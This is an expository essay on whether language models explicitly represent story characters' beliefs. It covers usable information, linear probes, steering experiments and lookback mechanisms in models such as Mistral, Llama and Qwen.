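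Linear readouts also give meaning to Kirsh's separability condition. Suppose a residual stream vector contains the sum bu + tv, where b is 1 if Sally thinks the marble is in the box and 0 if she thinks it is in the basket, t encodes the marble's true location in the same way, and u and v are fixed, non-parallel vectors. Both pieces of information are spread over the same entries of the vector, so dividing up the entries would not separate them. But if a readout's weights are perpendicular to v and not to u, its output depends on b and not on t, so the two pieces are separable for any system that reads along such a direction.

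The two measures can give different results. An investigator's linear readout might recover Sally's belief along a direction that no later layer uses. A linear readout may also miss something that the next layer computes, because a single MLP can combine signals in ways that no linear readout can.

### Usable information

Yilun Xu and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a mathematical version of the idea that what counts is how much a limited reader can extract. They contrast it with Claude Shannon's *mutual information*, which is

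I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who knows X. If X determines Y, no uncertainty remains, however hard it is to work Y out from X. A message encrypted with an unbreakable public-key cipher can therefore carry full mutual information about the original, even though nobody without the private key can recover it. This is because only one original fits the encrypted message. Processing X also cannot increase its mutual information with Y.

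Xu and colleagues replace the ideal observer with a set of functions, V, that a limited reader is able to use. Each function f takes an input x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. They define the uncertainty that remains for such a reader as

H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log₂ f[X](Y)].

The quantity −log₂ f[X](Y) is a penalty. It is zero if the reader gave the right answer a probability of 1, one bit if the reader gave it a half, and larger if the reader gave it less. E takes the average over cases, and "inf" selects the lowest average penalty that functions in V can reach or approach. The usable information that X provides about Y is how much this penalty falls when the reader gets to see X:

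I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the reader sees nothing. If V contains every function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

With a more limited V, the two behave differently. Deciphering a message can raise its usable information about the original from almost nothing to the full amount. Usable information also depends on direction. A reader who can multiply can work out the product of two large primes, but if they can't factorise large numbers, they can learn very little about the primes from the product.

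Kirsh's remark that computation makes information explicit fits this measure much better than it fits Shannon's. Going from ∛125 to 5 adds no information on Shannon's measure, because both expressions fully determine the answer, but it does add information on the first measure for any reader who can't take cube roots.

The formula also gives two ways to measure how explicit information is. We can fix the reader and measure how many bits it can use, or we can find the least powerful reader that can use all of them. The second is closer to Kirsh's own measure, and to looking for the simplest readout that works.

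### An example with eight cases

This example is an illustration, and real models may do nothing of the kind. A character sees an object in one of two places. Let s be 0 if it starts in the basket and 1 if it starts in the box. Let m be 1 if someone then moves it to the other place, and let w be 1 if the character is watching at that point. All eight combinations are equally likely. She changes her mind only if the object moves and she sees it move, so her belief is

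b = s XOR (m AND w),

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The object's true location is s XOR m. The last column shows a linear readout that answers "box" when 2s + m + w is at least 2.

| s | m | w | True location | Her belief b | Linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
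| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The triple (s, m, w) always determines b, and b is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the triple carries one bit of mutual information about b. The linear readout gets seven of the eight cases right. No linear readout of these three numbers can do better, because getting all eight right would require the weight on s to be both positive and negative. The weight must be positive because, when the object stays put, changing s from 0 to 1 changes her belief from 0 to 1. It must also be negative because, when the object moves and she watches, the same change in s changes her belief from 1 to 0.

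Now suppose the system adds two units, one that is 1 when m AND w holds and one that is 1 when s AND m AND w holds. A linear formula then gives the right answer in all eight cases:

b = s + (m AND w) − 2(s AND m AND w).

In the last row, for instance, this comes to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The new units contain only information that was already in the triple, but in a form that a weaker reader can use.

We can also calculate the usable information for a reader restricted to *logistic regression*, which turns a weighted sum like the one above into a probability. With only the triple, it is about 0.19 bits. For every case there is a mirror case with the other starting place, the same m and w, and the opposite belief. Knowing whether the object moved, or whether she watched, therefore gives this reader no reason to favour either answer. Its best policy is to go by s alone and be 75 percent confident that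 she still believes what she first saw. (The readout in the table is right more often, but this measure also penalises misplaced confidence, and on average the cautious policy does better.)

| What the reader sees | Mutual information with b | Usable by logistic regression | Best linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| s alone | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | 6 of 8 |
| True location alone | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | 6 of 8 |
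| s, m, w | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 7 of 8 |
| s, m, w and (m AND w) | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 7 of 8 |
| s, m, w and both added units | 1 bit | 1 bit | 8 of 8 |

Adding only the unit for (m AND w), which represents that she saw the object move, doesn't help this reader at all. What she concludes from seeing the object move depends on where it started, and a linear readout can't make one number reverse the effect of another.

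A readout of the object's true location matches her belief in six of the eight cases, although it doesn't depend on whether she was watching. It fails only in the two cases where her belief is false because the object moved while she wasn't watching. A readout of s, the starting location, also matches in six cases, but it is right in those two and fails when she watches the move. An investigator who used only false-belief stories therefore couldn't distinguish a record of the starting location from a record of her belief. Usable information depends on the mix of cases as well as on the reader, and a high value doesn't show that a state has her belief as its content.

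### Which reader?

One might object that these figures depend more on the reader we chose than on the system. Logistic regression can use 0.19 bits of the triple, while a small network with one hidden layer can use the whole bit because it can construct the two extra units. A reader as powerful as a language model can extract the character's belief from the raw words of the story. If we can choose any reader, we can therefore make almost any information count as explicit or inexplicit.

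The best reply is that we don't have to choose, because the network's own later layers are the relevant readers. On Kirsh's account, explicitness is relative to a system. A page of Hungarian is easy for some people to read and impossible for others, and who can read it is a fact about the page and the people. Similarly, what the vector at layer 20 makes available to the remaining layers is a fact about that network.

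Those layers can often do more than a linear readout. Let max(0, x) stand for x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, an operation that many MLPs apply to each of their hidden units. Then

b = s + max(0, m + w − 1) − 2 max(0, s + m + w − 2).

If s, m and w were all present in the vector at one position, a single MLP could therefore produce a linearly readable belief. A linear readout would find her belief largely missing at that layer and fully present at the next, even though the network was only one operation away from it at the earlier layer. If the three facts were at different positions in the text, attention would first have to bring them together.

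But "what the later layers can do" is ambiguous. If it means what they could compute with any weights, then 60 remaining layers are nearly as powerful as the whole model, and the raw words of the story again count as explicit. If it means what the trained layers actually compute, we are measuring whether the network uses the information rather than how accessible it is. It is more helpful to look at what the next few components are set up to read. An attention head with 128-dimensional keys can base them on at most 128 independent directions of a residual stream that may have several thousand. Information outside those directions doesn't affect that head's keys, even if a linear readout could easily find it.

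The later layers also contain many readers, and some may use a state that others don't. Some heads might read a state when the model predicts where Sally will look, while nothing reads it when the model predicts whether she will be surprised. It seems reasonable to call the state explicit for the first purpose and not for the second. This preserves Clark's point about variety of use and allows for Steiner's case of a state that only one process can reach, since such a state is still explicit for that process. The drawback is that we can't call a state explicit without saying which purpose or process it is explicit for.

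Finally, accessibility depends on the layer and word at which a state forms. At each layer, attention can retrieve from earlier words only what lower layers computed there. Suppose an 80-layer model first completes its representation of Sally's belief at layer 70, at the words "leaves the room". When the model processes the question, it can use that representation only in its last ten layers, which may be too few to work out an answer that depends on it. If the representation forms at the last layer, the model can't use it to process the question at all, although a linear readout at that layer would recover Sally's belief perfectly.

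## Can characters' beliefs be read from a model's activations?

Researchers can use only a linear readout of the activations of several language models to recover what a story character believes, with better than chance accuracy. They can recover what is true in the story more easily. It is much harder to show that a model uses the information the readout found, or that the information is about a belief at all.

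### Noor and the oat milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) started this line of work with *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*. They took short stories from BigToM, a dataset for testing theory of mind. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story and doesn't see it in the other. Zhu and colleagues followed each version with a statement about the pitcher, which gives four cases:

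| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Right according to Noor | Right in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | No | Yes |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | Yes | No |

They fed these texts to the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct and recorded the output of each of its roughly 1,000 attention heads at the last token. For every head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true according to the main character, and another to predict whether it was true according to an all-knowing observer, whom they called the oracle. Each probe was a logistic regression, like the limited reader in the eight-case example.

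Oracle probes were accurate on many heads, and the best reached 97.8 percent. Probes for the character's belief did no better than a coin toss on most heads, and the best averaged 78.3 percent over 100 splits of the data.

The mix of cases rules out two simple explanations of that 78.3 percent. If a head encoded only which milk was really in the pitcher, its probe would be right about Noor's belief in the first two rows and wrong in the last two. If it encoded only which milk she started with, the reverse would be true, and in both cases the probe would score 50 percent overall. The best head's probe scored about 81 percent on stories where the character saw the change and 76 percent on stories where she didn't.

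A head could also separately encode which milk the statement names and whether Noor saw the swap. Together these two facts determine the right answer, but a linear readout of them can get at most three of the four rows right. Zhu and colleagues picked the ten best heads from about a thousand, and all ten beat that 75 percent limit, but by less than four points. Some heads therefore probably carry a weak signal that combines the two facts.

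Part of the gap between the two kinds of probe may come from the labels. Whether a statement is right in fact depends only on whether it names the original milk or the replacement, but whether it is right according to Noor also depends on what she saw, so a probe has to combine the two facts. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the linear probes with small neural networks, accuracy rose overall, as we would expect if some heads encoded both facts without combining them.

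They also trained a probe to distinguish all four cases. Its best accuracy was 79 percent, where guessing would give 25. This is weaker evidence that the network combined the facts than 78.3 percent on a yes-or-no question, despite the larger margin over guessing, because a linear probe can identify all four cases from the two separate facts. An investigator can then look up Noor's view in the table.

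### What a successful probe shows

Even when a probe is accurate, it can be unclear what information it uses. In these stories, Noor always believes what she last saw, so the same probe would work whether a head encoded "this statement matches the last thing Noor saw" or "this statement matches what Noor believes". The story in which Anne telephones Sally would distinguish the two, because Sally would believe something she hadn't seen.

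The probe also reads the activations after the model has processed the statement, so it may detect the result of comparing the statement with the story. The model could have made that comparison when it reached the statement, without earlier forming a state that meant "Noor thinks it is oat milk".

Another reason for caution is that the information the probe found seems mostly not to have reached Mistral's answers. When Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral directly what the character believed, it was right in only 33 percent of the stories where she missed the change. The best head's probe was right in 76 percent of such stories. Some of Mistral's errors were odd. For example, in a story where a cat crushes a cook's tomatoes while he is out, Mistral correctly wrote that he believes they are ripe and perfect, but labeled this answer with the other option's letter.

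The probes therefore found a candidate vehicle for Noor's belief, but they didn't find a mechanism that reads it, which Dennett's definition of explicit representation requires. Strictly, they don't even show that her belief is potentially explicit. That would require Mistral itself to be able to derive the belief, and a probe may be doing the last step of the derivation.

### Larger models, fine-tuning and changes of wording

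Mistral is just one fairly small model. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) ran similar probes on twelve Llama-2 and Pythia models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They also used BigToM, but read the residual stream at the last token instead of individual attention heads.

Probes for the oracle's view again did very well, reaching 95 percent even on the smallest model, Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters. This score probably reflects how easy the label is to predict more than how well such a small model understands stories.

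Accuracy on the main character's belief was lower and rose with model size. It was about 60 percent for Pythia-12B and 80 percent for Llama-2-13B. Since these models are about the same size, Bortoletto and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from training, as Llama-2 saw nearly seven times as much text. In most models the character's belief became readable only in the middle layers, whereas the oracle's view was readable almost from the first layer. This makes sense if the network has to combine more facts to get the character's belief.

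Fine-tuning, which is further training to make a model follow instructions or hold a conversation, also raised probe accuracy, by up to 29 points for Llama-2-7B and 26 points for Pythia-6.9B, but by very little for Llama-2-70B. It may have taught the smaller models to work out beliefs they couldn't work out before, or it may have moved information they already had into a form that a linear probe can use. We can't tell which from these accuracies.

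Bortoletto and colleagues then changed the wording in four ways:

- They added ten random tokens to the statement.
- They added a second statement taken from an unrelated story.
- They specified that the statement was about the end of the story.
- They told the model what the character believed at the beginning.

Telling the model the initial belief improved accuracy on the character's belief. The other changes generally lowered it, including the one about the end of the story, which Bortoletto and colleagues had expected to help. Accuracy on the oracle's view stayed at about 95 percent or above.

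They conclude that the models' representations of other people's beliefs are brittle. If Llama-2 had a stable state meaning "Noor thinks it is oat milk", we might expect ten meaningless tokens not to change it. But those tokens come after the story, just before the probe reads the activations, so they might disrupt the comparison between statement and story without changing a state the model formed earlier. Reading the activations at the end of the story, before any statement, would help distinguish these possibilities.

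### Control tasks and new kinds of story

A probe on Llama-2-70B has more than 16,000 parameters, so it may be learning accidental patterns in the data. A *control task* tests for this by training the same kind of probe on labels that have no real connection to the activations. If that probe also does well, success on the real labels is weak evidence that beliefs can be read from the activations.

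Following a proposal by John Hewitt and Percy Liang, Bortoletto and colleagues randomly shuffled the belief labels and retrained the probes, and accuracy fell to chance. They also trained probes on activations compressed to between 2 and 1,000 dimensions. These probes generally kept most of the original accuracy with far fewer dimensions than the model has. Both results suggest that the original probes didn't succeed merely because they had many parameters.

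However, Bortoletto and colleagues also use the shuffled labels to argue that the results aren't a by-product of spurious correlations, and the test supports this less well than it seems to. Shuffling breaks the link between the labels and the character's belief, but also between the labels and anything correlated with that belief, such as what she last saw. A probe that relied only on what she last saw would therefore pass the test as easily as one that used her belief. Also, if the labels of the test stories are random, no probe can predict them better than chance, however prone it is to memorising. A more demanding control would assign an arbitrary label to something that recurs across stories, such as each character's name. A probe could then succeed on new stories by memorising names, and its accuracy would show how much it could memorise.

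To rule out correlates of belief, such as what a character last saw, a tester has to change the stories. The tester could train a probe on stories in which characters see or miss an event, then test it without retraining on stories in which someone tells the characters what happened. If the probe still worked, what a character last saw would no longer explain its success.

Zhu and colleagues ran a less strict test, training new probes on ToMi, a dataset of terse stories about people moving objects between containers. The heads that did well on BigToM tended to do well on ToMi too, with a correlation of 0.86. The same heads are therefore informative about both datasets, but because the probes were trained anew, this doesn't show that a single probe works for both. In any case, in ToMi stories like their example, where somebody leaves a room before another person moves a belt, what people believe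 still depends on what they saw.

### The same method with video

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, applied the method to models that take in video as well as text. They built a dataset, GridToM, in which two agents move around a small grid with three rooms. An agent who closes a door can no longer perceive what happens beyond it. The dataset has 1,296 pairs of videos and texts, half with true beliefs and half with false ones, and each pair includes a record of what each agent could perceive.

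In LLaVA-Next-Video, probes were accurate on many attention heads from the middle layers onwards, but not on heads in the initial layers. Li and colleagues report that a second model, Qwen2-VL, also supports their approach. They conclude that the heads encode other agents' beliefs in a form that a linear readout can recover.

This result is hard to interpret because an input was labelled correct only if it had both the right perspective and the right conclusion about the agent's belief. A probe could therefore do fairly well by detecting that the perspective was wrong, without any information about the belief. The simple grid world may also make the probes' task easier, since the whole dataset uses only 27 maps and a few patterns of movement. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure on MMToM-QA, which has more realistic videos. But the probes again show only that some information is available,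 and it is less clear here that the information concerns a belief.

### Changing the answer by changing the activations

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether these heads affect the model's answers about the character. They used *steering*, which means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it answers. They added ασθ to the output of each of the 16 heads with the best probes, where θ is a direction, σ is how widely the head's activations normally vary along that direction, and α sets the strength of the steering.

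They tried four directions on Mistral-7B and on DeepSeek-7B, a chat model of similar size. The first was random. The second made the probe for the character's belief more likely to classify the statement as right. The third made the oracle probe more likely to classify it as wrong. The fourth came from the four-case probe and pointed towards the case where the statement is wrong but the character thinks it is right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers about what the character believes. "Both" means that the model answered correctly for both versions of a story.

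| Push | Mistral: saw | Mistral: missed | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: saw | DeepSeek: missed | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| Random | 97 | 33 | 32 | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| Right for the character | 96 | 30 | 29 | 73 | 50 | 42 |
| Wrong in fact | 84 | 49 | 41 | 65 | 46 | 44 |
| Right for the character, wrong in fact | 85 | 66 | 58 | 63 | 74 | 38 |

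Random pushes did very little, so the larger effects depend on the direction of the push. But pushing towards the character's belief alone also did little. Zhu and colleagues suggest that strong signals about reality may overpower this push. Another possibility is that the model's later layers don't use the direction that works best for the probe.

Pushing activations along the direction that separates the two views doubled Mistral's score on the stories where the character missed the change. However, the table has only one case where the statement matches Noor's belief but is false, the one in which she misses the swap and the statement names the original milk. A push towards that case could make the model favour the original milk, or treat Noor as having missed the swap. Either would raise the score when she missed it and lower the score when she saw it. DeepSeek's results fit this pattern.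 Its score rose 27 points on stories where the character missed the change and fell 10 points on stories where the character saw it. Its score for getting both right was slightly below the result with random pushes.

Mistral's score on both versions rose from 31 to 58 percent, which such a bias can't explain by itself. Zhu and colleagues added the same vectors in both versions of each story, so the vectors can't have indicated whether the character saw the change. Any difference between the model's answers to the two versions must have come from its own processing of the text. The most natural explanation is that Mistral often had the relevant information, but its tendency to answer according to reality was so strong that the information didn't affect its answers until the vectors weakened that tendency.

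The steering experiment therefore comes closer than the probes to meeting Dennett's condition, because some part of Mistral reads information relevant to what the character believes. But that information could be whether she saw the event, and later layers could derive her belief from it. In that case, the heads that Zhu and colleagues changed would encode this information explicitly, and her belief would be potentially explicit there.

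With the same vectors, Mistral also answered more false-belief questions correctly on another task, ToMi (71 percent instead of 64). Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed, so the vectors don't seem to have made Mistral better at questions in general.

Bortoletto and colleagues got larger effects with a different method, *contrastive activation addition*. They ran a model on each story with the correct answer attached and again with the wrong answer, subtracted the second set of activations from the first, and averaged the differences over many stories. They then added the resulting vector to the model's activations while it answered new questions. This raised the share of stories for which Llama-2-13B-chat got both versions right from 47 to 91 percent, compared with 59 percent using Zhu and colleagues' method. Its scores improved both when the character saw the event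 and when she missed it, so the vector didn't merely push the model towards answers that described the original state of affairs.

They suggest that the vector isolates the direction for taking another agent's perspective. But one set of answers is correct and the other isn't, so the vector might push the model towards correct answers of any kind. Adding the vector also helped the model infer beliefs from people's actions, which fits both explanations. A better test would be to add it while the model answers questions that involve no other agent.

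### Information that a probe finds and the answer doesn't depend on

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) gives an example of the difference between what a probe can find and what controls a model's answer. The model reads a text saying, for example, that Anna believes a cup is blue but that the cup is really red. It then has to complete a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the cup itself.

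In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe on the activations at the colour words classified each colour word without error as coming from the part about Anna's belief or the part about reality. With shuffled labels, accuracy was near chance. The result isn't surprising, because attention can copy information from the word "believes" to the colour word a few tokens later.

Steele and colleagues also looked for the activations that control the answer. They used *distributed alignment search*, which finds a small set of directions such that an interchange intervention on those directions alone changes the answer to the colour from the other run. Directions that controlled the answer about Anna also controlled the answer about the real cup, at 87 to 95 percent of their full effect in three models. So these directions seem to carry "blue" or "red" without carrying whose view it is, although a probe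 can find that information at the same word. Steele and colleagues call them a value slot. (They describe the swap as happening at the moment of answering. A state there could be little more than the colour the model is about to name, and it would naturally serve both questions.)

A second set of directions, which Steele and colleagues call the router, determines at the end of the question whether the model gives Anna's colour or the real one. They took the router's activations from a text about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, and inserted them into a question that the model would normally answer with the real colour. The model then gave Anna's colour every time, not the colour from the other text. A matching set of directions switched answers from Anna's colour to the real one.

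They then removed the router's directions from otherwise normal runs. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy on Anna's belief fell from 96 percent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made almost no difference. The removal test matters because an interchange intervention can sometimes change an answer through activations that the model doesn't normally use.

Of these findings, the router is the best candidate for fully meeting Dennett's condition, because it has an identifiable vehicle that the rest of the network depends on in normal operation. But its content is roughly "answer according to what Anna thinks", which doesn't mention a cup or a colour. The value slot supplies "blue" but doesn't identify Anna. The model can answer using both, but neither one means "Anna thinks the cup is blue". Whether the pair counts as an explicit representation of her belief depends on whether some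 state combines the two before the model answers. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether these states meet the standards for belief that Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have proposed.

Stating Anna's belief also makes the task easier than the Sally story. In other texts, Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red, so the model must infer Carol's belief. Changing which painter she saw changed the model's answer about 99 percent of the time. In models without instruction tuning, directions that controlled stated beliefs had 74 to 97 percent of their usual effect on inferred ones, and vice versa. The value slot therefore does more than record a colour that the text attaches to the word "believes". But in these texts, as in the stories about Noor, a character's belief always matches what she saw, so a model could answer correctly by giving the colour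 Carol saw being painted.

### Which models researchers have examined

These four studies examined the activations of Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-7B, Llama-2, Pythia, LLaVA-Next-Video, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2. All of these models came out by the end of 2024, and most of the versions studied have between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Steele and colleagues found that three models with about 3 billion parameters couldn't reliably do the task with the two painters, while three with 7 billion could. They also tested larger commercial models, including GPT-4o, which made no errors, but they couldn't examine those models' activations because the developers' interfaces don't give access to them.

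None of these studies examined a reasoning model's activations, so their results may not apply to reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of steps before answering. A reasoning model could write "Noor didn't see the swap, so she still thinks it is oat milk" and then read her belief from its own text. A probe at the end of the story would miss this, even if the model always wrote such a sentence and relied on it.

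## Does a model store a character's belief or work it out when asked?

The belief table and the event log both give the right answer about Sally, but only the table contains her belief before anyone asks. To find out which one a language model resembles, we need to know when the model combines the facts about Sally, not just whether a probe can find the result. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how three models get from a story to an answer. On its account, the models record who did what to which object while reading, and seem to work out most of what a character believes once they reach the question.

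### Bob's bottle and Carla's cup

Prakash and colleagues wrote a set of simple stories called CausalToM. In one, Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes the bottle or the cup contains.

The prompt begins by instructing the model to track each character's beliefs and to answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container. It also states that a character forms a belief only by performing an action or observing it. The model should therefore answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes is in the bottle, but "unknown" when asked what he believes is in the cup. Some versions add sentences about who can see whom. If Bob can observe Carla's actions, the right answer about the cup becomes "coffee".

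The stories are this plain so that an investigator can change any name, container or drink and the story will still make sense. Stories in BigToM, the source of the one about Noor and the oat milk, often can't be changed this freely. For example, if opening a gate causes a flood in a BigToM story, a version where the gate stays shut can't include the flood.

However, no character in a CausalToM story has a false belief. Bob either has a true belief about the cup or has none. The stories test whether a model distinguishes what each character knows from what they don't, which is easier than predicting that Sally will look in the wrong place.

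Most of the 15 models that Prakash and colleagues tested did poorly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct got 35 percent right without the sentences about who can see whom and 9 percent with them. Prakash and colleagues studied the three models that scored above 80 percent on both versions: Llama-3-70B-Instruct (95 and 92 percent), Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct (88 and 97 percent) and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (96 and 91 percent). Each experiment used 80 samples that the model answered correctly, so the results don't explain why the models sometimes fail.

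### Ordering IDs and lookbacks

A *lookback* works like a cloakroom. The attendant writes a number on two tags, puts one on your coat and gives you the other. When you come back, the attendant finds the coat with the matching tag and gives it to you. In a lookback, the number is the *source reference*, the tag on the coat is the *address*, your tag is the *pointer*, and the coat is the *payload*.

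In a transformer, the address and the payload are stored together in the residual stream at an earlier word, and the pointer is stored at a later one. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. If they match, the head attends to the earlier word and copies the payload to the later one.

The numbers on the tags are *ordering IDs*, which mark whether something is the first or second of its kind in the story. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first container and beer the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are the second of their kinds.

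Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model answers it as follows:

1. While reading the story, it copies Carla's ID and the cup's ID to the word "coffee". These form an address there, and coffee's own ID is the payload.
2. When it reaches the question, it copies the IDs of Carla and the cup to the question's mentions of them, and then to the last token, the colon after "Answer". These form a pointer.
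3. In the *binding lookback*, the pointer matches the address at "coffee", and the model retrieves the ID for "second drink".
4. In the *answer lookback*, "second drink" becomes a pointer itself. It matches the ID at the word "coffee", and this time the model retrieves the word.

The model attends to the same word twice, first to identify the right drink and then to retrieve its name. If the question is about Bob and the cup, the pointer combines the first character with the second container. Neither drink has that address, so the model has nothing to retrieve and answers "unknown".

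### Swapping the pointer

Prakash and colleagues tested each step with interchange interventions at all 80 layers of Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Their most convincing test is of the pointer in the answer lookback.

In the original story, Bob fills the bottle with beer and Carla fills the cup with coffee, so the right answer for Carla is "coffee". A second story puts Carla first and changes the drinks. If she fills the cup with tea, for example, the right answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token of the second story into the run on the original.

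Copying a layer after 56 made the model answer "tea". By then, the last token carries the name of the drink. Copying a layer between 34 and 52 instead made the model answer "beer", which was not its answer to either story.

The model should have answered "tea" if the copied activations carried that word, and still answered "coffee" if they carried nothing relevant. The answer "beer" makes sense if the activations carried something like "the first drink", because tea comes first in the second story and beer comes first in the original. "Beer" is also a strange answer for Carla, since she didn't fill the bottle and nothing in the story indicates that she saw Bob fill it.

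In a story with only two drinks, though, a patch might also produce "beer" just by stopping the model from giving its normal answer. With three drinks, there are two wrong answers, and the pointer has to select a specific one. Prakash and colleagues repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three characters, three containers and three drinks, and reported the same mechanism.

### Where the binding happens

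Prakash and colleagues tested the record at the drink words with a second story that had the same characters, containers and drinks but reversed the order of the two sentences. They replaced the activations at "beer" and "coffee" in the first story with those at the same words in the second. Because the words were identical, the activations could differ only in what the model had added from context. Replacing them in layers 33 to 38 made the model answer with the other drink. The activations at the drink words in those layers therefore seem to contain the IDs of the character, the container and the drink.

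Prakash and colleagues located the source references by changing the IDs at the names and containers. In the cloakroom, if the attendant changes the number before copying it onto the tags, the tags still match. Similarly, changing the IDs at "Carla" and "cup" should make no difference as long as the model then copies the new IDs to both the address and the pointer. This change alone did not reliably make the model answer with the other drink. But when the researchers also held the activations at the drink words fixed, so that only the pointer could change, the model switched to the other drink. This worked in layers 20 to 34. Together, these results are good evidence that both copies come from the same source, since a model that simply looked for the word "Carla" would not be expected to behave this way.

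For the main experiments on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Prakash and colleagues also searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream. Swapping only those directions had similar effects to replacing whole vectors.

### When Bob can see Carla

The records described so far don't capture whether Bob saw what Carla did. For stories that include this information, Prakash and colleagues propose a third step, the *visibility lookback*. The model forms a *visibility ID* at the sentence "Bob can observe Carla's actions" and uses it to retrieve information about Carla when a question concerns Bob.

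They started with stories in which Bob can't see Carla, so the right answer about the cup was "unknown", and inserted activations from stories in which one character can see the other. Replacing the activations at the sentences about who can see whom changed "unknown" to the name of the drink in layers 10 to 23. Replacing those at the question and answer tokens had the same effect after layer 31. In layers 24 to 31, only replacing both changed the answer.

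Prakash and colleagues infer that a lookback takes place in layers 24 to 31. Replacing only one side in those layers would leave a pointer and an address that don't match. This is reasonable, but the gap could have another cause. If several attention heads copied the information gradually, each side would hold only part of it halfway through, and replacing one side might not be enough. The evidence for a matching pair of tags is weaker here than in the answer lookback, where the swap produced a specific and unexpected answer.

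Prakash and colleagues are also unsure what the payload is. They blocked attention from the second visibility sentence to earlier sentences, and the model then often failed to produce the expected answer. Some of these failures could occur because the model needs that attention to retrieve the characters' IDs. The model should have those IDs by layer 15, but the failures continued after that layer, especially when the second visibility sentence could attend to neither the other visibility sentence nor the story sentence about the observed character. They suggest that the payload is the observed character's ID, which the model then uses to find the right drink.

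In a story with two characters, it is very hard to establish what the payload stands for. Carla is the second character and fills the second container with the second drink, so a payload that leads to "coffee" could stand for Carla, the container or the drink. If it stands for Carla, the model has recorded before the question that Bob has access to whatever Carla did. If it stands for the drink, the model may already have recorded something close to Bob's belief about the cup. Stories with three characters could help to distinguish these possibilities, but none of the three models could reliably answer the visibility questions in such stories.

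### Other models and longer stories

Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave similar results in the two-character stories, although Prakash and colleagues replaced only whole vectors in these tests because searching for directions would have taken too much computing power.

They also ran some of the experiments on BigToM, where characters can have false beliefs. In one, the right answer to the original story was "almond milk", the second of two possibilities. They copied in the activations at the last token from an unrelated story whose answer was "thrilling plot", the first of two possibilities. In layers 33 to 51, this made the model answer "oat milk", the first possibility in the original story. After layer 59, it made the model answer "thrilling plot". The visibility experiments followed a similar pattern to those on CausalToM.

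Prakash and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because they couldn't repeat every experiment. They also found that the residual-stream directions carrying the IDs differ between BigToM and CausalToM, although the model seems to use the same kind of record in both.

Ordering IDs also become less reliable in longer texts. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves what. They found that the models use position in the list and two other kinds of pointer. One uses the word in the question, such as "Ann", to find the word that goes with it. The other points directly at the answer word. With 20 pairs in the list, position explained the answers well near the beginning and the end, but only about 20 percent of them in the middle. A combination of all three matched the models' output probabilities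 with 95 percent agreement. The account of Bob and Carla may therefore be right for a story with two or three characters but incomplete for one with twenty.

### What is explicit, and when

The stages in Llama-3-70B-Instruct fit the earlier categories fairly well:

| What the model holds | Where | Layers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which character or container comes first or second | Names and containers in the story | 20–34 | Explicit before the question |
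| Which character, container and drink go together | Drink words | 33–38 | Explicit before the question |
| Whether one character can see the other | Visibility sentences | 10–23 | Explicit before the question |
| Something about what the other character did | Question and answer tokens | After 31 | Explicit once asked, but with uncertain content |
| Which drink is the answer | Last token | 34–52 | Explicit once asked |
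| The name of that drink | Last token | After 56 | Explicit once asked |
| "Bob believes the cup contains coffee" | No single place found | – | Apparently potentially explicit until asked |
| How to get from seeing to believing | Weights | – | Tacit |

The records in the first three rows meet Dennett's conditions for explicit representation. Each has a vehicle, and the interventions show that later parts of the model use it. The question can't affect how these records form, because it comes later in the prompt and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

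By contrast, Prakash and colleagues found no separate state before the question that means "Bob believes the cup contains coffee". The model has a record of what Carla did and a record that Bob could see her, and it can work out the right answer from them. We would expect this if the attribution were potentially explicit.

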